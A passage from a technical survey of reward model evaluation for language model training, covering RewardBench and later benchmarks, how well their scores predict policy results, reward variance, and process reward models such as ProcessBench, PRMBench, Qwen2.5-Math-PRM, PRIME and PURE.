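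Several of these descendants changed the loss or the output layer of the 27B model. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of these, scored 95.0 on RewardBench, ahead of the v0.2 model's 94.3. But its average across seven benchmarks was 71.0, slightly below v0.2's 71.2, and the other variants of the 27B model also fell behind v0.2. A new entry at the top of the leaderboard could therefore be a small variation on an existing model.

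ArmoRM labelled almost three-quarters of Skywork's original pairs and helped select them, so any of its biases could pass to every model trained on the set. If several of these models score a response highly, their agreement is weaker evidence of its quality than agreement between models with independent training data.

Skywork later used the v0.2 pairs as the starting point for its second generation of reward models. The first generation also remained popular. In July 2026, Skywork's 8B v0.2 model and ArmoRM were the two most downloaded in a pool of reward models on Hugging Face, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026).

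## October 2024 to June 2025: Do benchmark scores predict training results?

By autumn 2024, developers routinely chose reward models by their RewardBench scores, although the benchmark's creators had left open whether a higher score led to a better policy. Four research groups published tests of this in October. Each used a set of reward models for best-of-N, DPO or PPO and reported the correlation between benchmark scores and results. Correlation coefficients run from 1 (the two always rise together) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one falls as the other rises). Pearson correlations use the scores themselves, and Spearman correlations use only the rankings.

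### Ten reward models with known errors

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models instead of people as the standard. They trained ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct, swapping the labels on a different share of the training pairs for each. Each model served in turn as the "true" reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 combinations. A substitute's accuracy was the percentage of RewardBench pairs that it ranked in the same order as the true reward.

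The team then optimised a policy with the substitute and another with the true reward. If $J$ is a policy's average true reward, the substitute's result is

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{J_{\text{substitute}}-J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{start}}}$$

For example, if the average starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 with the true reward but only 2.5 with the substitute, the share is 0.75.

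| Correlation between accuracy and share of gain | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |

More accurate reward models usually produced better policies, but models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different ones. The team ranked the policies and averaged the reciprocal rank of the one produced by the most accurate reward model, so that first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, so the most accurate reward model often did not produce the best policy.

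Accuracy on one kind of prompt predicted results even less well under PPO. For maths, the correlation between accuracy and the result was 0.61 for best-of-N but 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggested that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO training. They also found that a test predicts results better if it has more responses per prompt, even with the same annotation budget.

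The ten reward models differed only in the number of random label errors in their training data. Public reward models also differ in starting model, training data and loss, and they have systematic faults such as scoring longer responses higher. Accuracy therefore probably predicts training results less well for public models.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 users chose between the responses of 20 chatbots. The other contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction-following. Each of these prompts has 32 responses sampled from a single language model, so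 the reward model has to find a correct answer among many similar attempts, as it would in best-of-N. The team mostly left out prompts that the language model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

To test which benchmark scores predicted training results, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately with nine leading reward models. The model first generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team used the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen response and drew the rejected one at random from the ranking. After running DPO on these pairs, the team put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names for six days. These policies and three unmodified Llama models received 12,190 votes in total.

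| Reward model | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 1189 |
| None (the original policy) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

The margin of error is about plus or minus ten points. The best policy gained 38 points, which on the usual Arena scale means winning about 55% of votes against the original. It also closed three-quarters of the gap to the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 1228. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. Three of these, NVIDIA's Nemotron and the two Skywork models, had been among the highest scorers on RewardBench.

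Among these nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. Accuracy on PPE's human comparisons had a correlation of 0.77 with those results. This correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one of them. The accuracy of a reward model's overall ranking of the 20 chatbots barely predicted the Arena results.

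With nine data points, the true correlation behind the 0.77 estimate could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.95. The team also compared many combinations of metric and category, so some would match the results well by chance. The benchmark's human comparisons, 7,000 of the training prompts and the final votes all came from the same website, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for another group of users. Four of the researchers had also worked on the Athene models, although the voters did not know which policy they were judging.

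### RMB and RM-Bench

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to cover a wider range of situations. They sorted about 3,200 real user prompts into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, collected responses from 14 language models and had GPT-4 Turbo grade them. The benchmark has more than 18,000 pairs of responses, as well as lists in which one response is better than at least two others. To get a list right, a reward model must score the best response above all the others. If a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it gets a list with three worse responses right only 51% of the time.

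To check RMB, Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick the best of five responses to prompts from MixEval, Arena Hard and AdvBench, a safety test. The reward models' rankings on these outside tests correlated positively with their rankings on RMB, generally more strongly for lists than for pairs, but poorly with their rankings on RewardBench. GPT-4 Turbo labelled RMB and is also the usual judge for Arena Hard, so shared preferences may explain part of that correlation. The team did not test reinforcement learning, which it considered too slow and unstable.

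A single average can also hide a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the ten best reward models on RMB, the rankings for the two had a correlation of −0.57, so a developer who picked the top model for one would often have picked a model that was weak on the other.

The fourth benchmark, *RM-Bench*, tests whether a reward model detects small errors. Older benchmarks often paired a strong chatbot's response with a weak one's, which a reward model can tell apart by style. In about four-fifths of RM-Bench's pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses. The rest test whether a reward model scores a refusal higher than a harmful response. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful responses. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The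 reward model URM scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt's correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones. Most reward models did much worse on the hard comparisons. Researchers still used this design in 2026, for example in *AdaJudge*.

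The RM-Bench team compared four reward models from Ai2's Tulu 2.5 series with the policies Ai2 had trained on them using PPO. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results in maths, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. The team described the RM-Bench correlation as strong in the paper's abstract, but neither correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51). The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably from four reward models on three kinds of task, and points that share a reward model are not independent.

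### Why the four tests disagree

| Test | Reward models compared | Use of the scores | RewardBench's correlation with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Ten, with different amounts of label noise | Best-of-N and PPO | 0.75 and 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | Nine leading public models | DPO | Negative |
| Zhou and colleagues | Public scalar models | Best-of-5 | Poor |
| *RM-Bench* | Four Tulu models | PPO | 0.21 |

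One likely reason for the spread is that the studies covered different ranges of model quality. Wen and colleagues included reward models deliberately trained on many wrong labels, whereas Frick and colleagues took nine of the strongest available. A benchmark can separate bad reward models from good ones and still fail to rank the good ones correctly. Tuning to RewardBench would also matter most among its top scorers. A developer choosing between the first and tenth models on a leaderboard is comparing strong models, as Frick and colleagues did.

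### Accurate scores with too little spread

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, March 2025) gave a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from.

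They measured the distances by the reward variance, which is the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's mean reward $\bar r$ for that prompt:

$$V = \text{average of } (r-\bar r)^2$$

In an invented example, two reward models give scores from −1 to 1 over all possible text. The policy writes one of four responses to a prompt, each with probability 0.25.

| Response | Model A | Model B |
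|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Third | −0.3 | 0.49 |
| Worst | −0.9 | 0.48 |
| Reward variance | 0.45 | 0.00025 |

Both models rank all six pairs correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. Model B gives very high and very low scores only to text that this policy almost never writes. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, the training step for a response is proportional to its probability times $(r-\bar r)$. For the best response, that is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 with Model A and 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 with Model B, so the first step is 45 times smaller with Model B.

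Razin and colleagues proved that progress remains slow after the first step. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Model B's variance is 1,800 times smaller, so its minimum time is about 12 times longer if everything else is equal. They also proved that, for the simplified policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while a very inaccurate one improves the policy quickly. Spread doesn't matter in best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

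The variance also depends on the policy. A second policy might often write the text that Model B gives extreme scores, and it would then learn quickly from Model B. Therefore, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

The researchers tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using ArmoRM's scores in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale because multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold.

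| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Training on the compressed model raised ArmoRM's score much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the less accurate models even raised the score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

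The negative correlation for accuracy comes partly from the artificial sixth model, as the researchers acknowledged. They also tested four public reward models on several policies, and the best choice changed with the policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four, had the highest variance for every policy. High variance speeds up learning, and training with RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest rise in its own score. Because the model was inaccurate, that rise did not carry over to ArmoRM's score.

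The effect may be smaller with some algorithms. These experiments mainly used RLOO, which, like NVIDIA's version of REINFORCE, subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would make the steps for Models A and B almost equal, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO too. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies any noise in nearly equal scores.

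### RewardBench 2

Ai2 released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them questions from real users that had not appeared in public datasets. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with 20 common tests of language models and removed any that overlapped.

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors |
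| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Break the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines an unsuitable request | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect answers |

The checks varied by domain. For factuality, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both judged the responses, and the team discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, roughly 30% of the total. Programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and people checked every maths and safety item.

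In five domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so guessing gives 25%. Ties uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. The Ties result also depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 5.0 for red, 4.6 for green and 3.0 for brown would pass, because the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4. No other part of the benchmark uses the distances between scores.

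Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because they must rank the correct response above three rejected ones instead of one. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would do this only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Precise instruction following was the hardest domain. Skywork's original 27B model scored 40.3% on it, compared with an average of 75.8% across all domains.

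### Best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger best-of-N test than the earlier groups. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Each of 113 reward models then picked the best response to each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of their chosen responses on the seven tests. Factuality was the most predictive RewardBench 2 domain.

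The team deliberately chose a weak policy because stronger ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a policy with plenty of room for improvement and to reward models of widely varying quality. It is less useful for choosing between two good reward models for a strong policy.

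The team used PPO to train the same policy with 17 of its own reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference pairs scored 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, with Tulu pairs in the data | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
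| Three built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, on Tulu pairs with swapped labels | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, on Skywork pairs only | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models. The worst one, which scored 6.1, cut the policy's average to 38.0. But among the nine in the first row, a spread of almost 19 points on the benchmark had no visible effect on the policy. The best policy, at 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest score of the nine, 55.5. It beat the DPO version by only 0.4 points. The PPO figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the best saved checkpoint of each run.

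### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they did poorly in PPO. The top scorer, at 72.6, raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, while one of the models with swapped labels, which scored 41.4, raised it by 2.3. The gap remained when the team reran PPO with these reward models and a weaker KL penalty. The three Llama 3.1 8B Instruct models also led the other 14 on the first RewardBench, so the older benchmark would not have predicted the PPO results any better.

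Malik and colleagues concluded that a reward model used for PPO should have the same lineage as the policy. The difference in lineage was small here. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so they share a tokenizer and the original training on general text, and differ only in the later training that turned them into chatbots. The match also did not have to be exact, since reward models built from the final version of Tulu 3 8B, after its own reinforcement learning, worked well for the earlier SFT version.

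The experiment does not show why lineage matters. In a separate test, the team found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from their own starting model or a related model. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards responses typical of Llama rather than better ones. Low reward variance is another possible cause, but the team did not report the variance for these runs.

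### Copying the recipe

The team advises developers who use PPO to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model rather than its checkpoint, the file of trained weights. That means training a new reward model on the same data with the same settings, starting from a model related to the developer's policy.

Two comparisons within the 17 runs support this. In the first, the reward models were trained on both datasets with the same learning rate and one pass over the data. Two reward models built from Llama produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8, while one built from Tulu produced a policy that scored 60.4, although the Tulu reward model itself scored about four points lower on the benchmark. In the second, the reward models were trained on the Tulu pairs alone with the same settings. The policy from the Llama version scored 56.4, and the policies from two Tulu versions scored 59.5 and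 60.3.

A reward model trained on the Skywork pairs, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, is a counterexample. It had the right lineage and scored 67.1 on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it reached only 57.0. Malik and colleagues attribute this to mismatched prompts, because PPO used prompts from the Tulu preference data and the Skywork set covers different ones. A recipe therefore needs adapting to the PPO prompts as well as to the policy. The runs also don't show that a high-scoring recipe beats an ordinary one, since the policies in the first row of the table all ended within 1.2 points of one another.

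All 17 runs trained the same policy, and every mismatched reward model started from the same Llama model. A natural next test would be to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both groups of reward models. The Llama-based ones should do better if lineage is the cause, but if they did badly again, the problem would lie in the reward models themselves.

The team also used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to program. Razin and colleagues did mix them, training Llama and Pythia policies with reward models built from Gemma. The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues also mixed model families, and its results do not fit the lineage rule. InternLM2-7B-Reward, from another family, raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 26 Arena points, while Skywork's 8B reward model, built from that same Llama model, brought no gain. The policy generated all its responses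 before training began, so it could not drift towards a reward model's weaknesses step by step, as it can in PPO. The lineage rule may apply only to training in which the policy keeps generating new responses.

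## December 2024 to mid-2025: Process reward models are re-examined

Until late 2024, developers tested process reward models mainly with best-of-N, which shows only whether the chosen solution ends in the right answer. Two new benchmarks then measured how well the models judge individual steps, and most open models did badly. During the same months, DeepSeek explained why it had trained a leading reasoning model without process rewards, and other groups looked for ways to make them work in training.

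### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by 12 Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the model being tested has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is hard to say whether a valid calculation from a wrong value is correct.

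The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics. Three of them checked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

The benchmark's score balances two accuracies. If a model finds the first error in $a$ per cent of the flawed solutions and accepts $b$ per cent of the sound ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

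$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

One model trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones. The ordinary average of these two figures is 49.5, but the model's F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 7.7.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data (8B) | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
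| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork (7B) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Trained on PRM800K by the Qwen team (7B) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

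The last four models are general language models that the team only prompted to look for the first error. All four did better than every process reward model in the test, and their lead over the published ones was largest on olympiad problems. Much of this advantage comes from size and from reasoning before answering. Small prompted models did poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted and 56.5 after training on PRM800K's human labels. Training a model to judge steps therefore helped a lot at the same size, but the published models were trained on weaker labels.

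### Nine kinds of error

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of mistake process reward models miss. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular fault, such as a redundant step, circular reasoning, a contradiction or a missing condition. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, to check whether models accept different routes to the same answer. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged more than 92% of the alterations correct.

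The main score combines the F1 scores for recognising correct and wrong steps. People scored 83.8. The best language models, o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on a sample of only 394 problems. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0, below the 50.0 expected from guessing. Several models accepted far too many wrong steps. For example, RLHFlow's model trained on DeepSeek data classified 95% of correct steps correctly but only 13% of wrong ones.

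Process reward models had particular trouble with redundant steps. This partly depends on how an error is defined, since a redundant step can still be correct. When the Qwen team trained on PRM800K, for example, it counted "neutral" steps, which make no progress, as correct.

### Three sources of labels

The Qwen team had run into the problem while building its own process reward model. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, it trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on step labels from three sources: Monte Carlo estimation with eight sampled continuations per step, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct acting as a judge, and PRM800K's human labels, excluding those for problems that also appear in the test.

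The best-of-8 column below gives average accuracy over seven maths and science tests when the reward model chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Majority voting scored 66.2 on the same solutions.

| Step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
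| Language-model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave by far the best step judgement with the least data. They covered only MATH problems, yet their advantage carried over to the harder olympiad sets. However, the human labels were also applied to different solutions, so the second and third rows, which differ only in their labels, are a cleaner test. In that comparison, the judge's labels led to a lower score on GSM8K (60.9 against 74.0) but about twice the score on OlympiadBench (39.4 against 19.4).

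On OlympiadBench, the model trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41% of the sound solutions. This is consistent with Monte Carlo labeling's known tendency to mark correct steps as wrong on hard problems. The Qwen team objects more broadly that Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of future success, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

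The team's remedy, consensus filtering, combines the two automatic methods. It keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge place the first error at the same step. For example, it drops the whole solution if the Monte Carlo labels put the first error at step 4 and the judge puts it at step 6.

The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter can't catch mistakes that both methods make, and shared mistakes are a real possibility because the judge and the models that wrote the continuations all belonged to the Qwen2.5 family.

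Filtering also settled whether hard or soft Monte Carlo labels work better, a question on which earlier studies had differed. The two worked about equally well on 3 million solutions, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering cut the set to 1.5 million. The team argued that giving a correct step a soft label such as 0.5 blurs the line between right and wrong, and that noise had hidden this effect before filtering. When the team required more than one successful continuation to label a step correct, results worsened as the required number rose.

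The team then trained and released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in two sizes, using filtered hard labels. The table compares them with Qwen's own outcome reward model.

| Method | Best-of-8, 7B policy | Best-of-8, 72B policy | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2 | 70.2 | not applicable |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 69.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 70.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (outcome) | 68.9 | 70.8 | 38.9 |

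The smaller model was better at finding errors than the 72-billion-parameter judge that had helped filter its data (73.5 against 61.2). In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result of the models compared, although the paper's own method beat it on the MATH part.

The benefit was much smaller for choosing answers than for finding errors. The 72B process reward model scored twice as high as the outcome reward model on ProcessBench, but the two were almost level in best-of-8. With 64 solutions per problem, on a partly different set of tests, the outcome model led 60.5 to 59.2. The Qwen team did not train a policy with either process reward model, so these results cover only finding errors and selecting answers.

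### Why best-of-N had hidden the problem

Best-of-N gives full credit for a correct final answer, even if the solution contains wrong steps. In ProcessBench, the share of solutions with correct final answers that contained at least one wrong step rose steeply with problem difficulty.

| Problem set | Correct answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5 |
| MATH | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2 |
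| Omni-MATH | 51.8 |

If a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, a reward model that misses the error can select that solution and gain a point. A model that detects the error may instead select a solution with a wrong answer and lose the point, even though it scored the first solution correctly.

Most open models overlooked wrong steps in solutions that reached a correct answer. The Qwen team measured how often each model located the error in the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench. Averaged over the four problem sets, the rate was 13.9% for Math-Shepherd, 27.8% for Skywork's 7B model and 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM reached 53.9% at 7B and 58.1% at 72B. These averages give seven GSM8K solutions the same weight as 259 from Omni-MATH. Counting every solution equally raises the 72B model's rate to about 66%.

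Math-Shepherd and Skywork's 7B model gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score largely determines a solution's rank, these models worked much like outcome reward models.

Song and colleagues found almost no relation between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 results for seven process reward models (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd, the worst of the seven at judging steps, selected slightly better answers than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% against 73.4%). But all seven best-of-8 scores were within 2.4 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to chance. Developers who had compared process reward models by best-of-N were therefore relying on small differences in a test that barely measured step judgement.

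### DeepSeek's case against process rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weights reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained through GRPO with rewards from simple programs that checked the response's format and whether its final answer was correct or its code passed tests. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

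DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", another name for over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the training.

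DeepSeek gave these as reasons, not measurements, and added that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that the report places the attempts only in the early stages of the project. DeepSeek's first experiments used models with 7 and 16 billion weights, which failed to improve on AIME even with answer checks. If the process-reward trials used the same models, they may have failed for reasons other than those DeepSeek gave.

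The third objection also applies to outcome reward models, and DeepSeek used neither kind for reasoning tasks. It used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

Answer checks also have a weakness, since they reward solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues cited their Omni-MATH figure of 51.8% as a sign of this weakness.

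### Step rewards without step labels

One way around the first two objections was to avoid defining or labelling steps at all. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained a model only on whether whole solutions were correct and derived the step rewards from its probabilities. They used the implicit reward known from DPO. If $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's probability of writing response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is that of a frozen reference model, the reward is

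$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Adding up the terms for the tokens in step $t$ gives that step's reward:

$$r_t=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{step }t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

Suppose a step has three tokens. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and the reference model gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The ratios are 2, 1 and 1.5, and their product is 3. With $\beta=0.05$, the value the team used, the step's reward is 0.05 × log 3 = 0.055. The reward is negative when the trained model gives the step a lower probability than the reference model does.

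The running total of these rewards, $q_t$, also has a meaning. Yuan and colleagues proved that

$$q_t=\beta\log\left(\text{average of } e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right)$$

where the average is over all the ways the reference model might complete the response from step $t$. To see why, note that $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. This ratio is the ratio for the text so far times the ratio for the continuation. Averaging the second factor over the reference model's continuations cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves the sum of the trained model's probabilities, which is 1. Only the ratio for the text so far remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

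The running total therefore predicts the final reward, as a Monte Carlo estimate does, but without sampling. The proof holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the model's own score for the finished response, but not that the step rewards or the score are accurate.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, then tested the resulting reward models with best-of-N selection on MATH500, using three policies and up to 64 solutions per problem. The version trained with the DPO loss averaged 50.4%, against 47.8% for the team's rerun of Math-Shepherd's method on the same problems. A version trained with a cross-entropy loss averaged 48.4% and used about 1/39 of the computation that Math-Shepherd's method needed. Adding Monte Carlo step labels did not improve the results further.

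The team achieved part of the result without reward training. Using the original Llama model's probabilities as the reward gave an average of 45.8%, about the same as the published Math-Shepherd model's 45.6%.

In the Qwen team's tests, two released models of this type, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, scored only about 31 on ProcessBench. In best-of-8, they scored 61.6 and 62.0, below the 66.2 from majority voting. For best-of-8, the Qwen team multiplied the step scores, which may not suit rewards built from log-ratios.

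### PRIME

Several of the same researchers brought implicit rewards into reinforcement learning with PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards). The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes the change as a move from scoring finished answers to computing the policy's updates. In each round, the policy writes several responses per problem and a program checks the answers. Those results update the implicit reward model, which then supplies a reward for every token. According to another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME adds these token rewards to the answer reward and compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

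PRIME addresses DeepSeek's objections fairly directly. It rewards individual tokens instead of steps, doesn't require anyone to label them, and continuously retrains the reward model on the policy's latest responses. But it still needs a known answer for every problem, so it can't extend training to tasks where answers can't be checked.

### PURE

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept an ordinary process reward model and changed how its scores affect the policy. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest reward instead, as many developers already did when ranking solutions. If step $w$ has the lowest reward, the credit for step $t$ is

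$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_1,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

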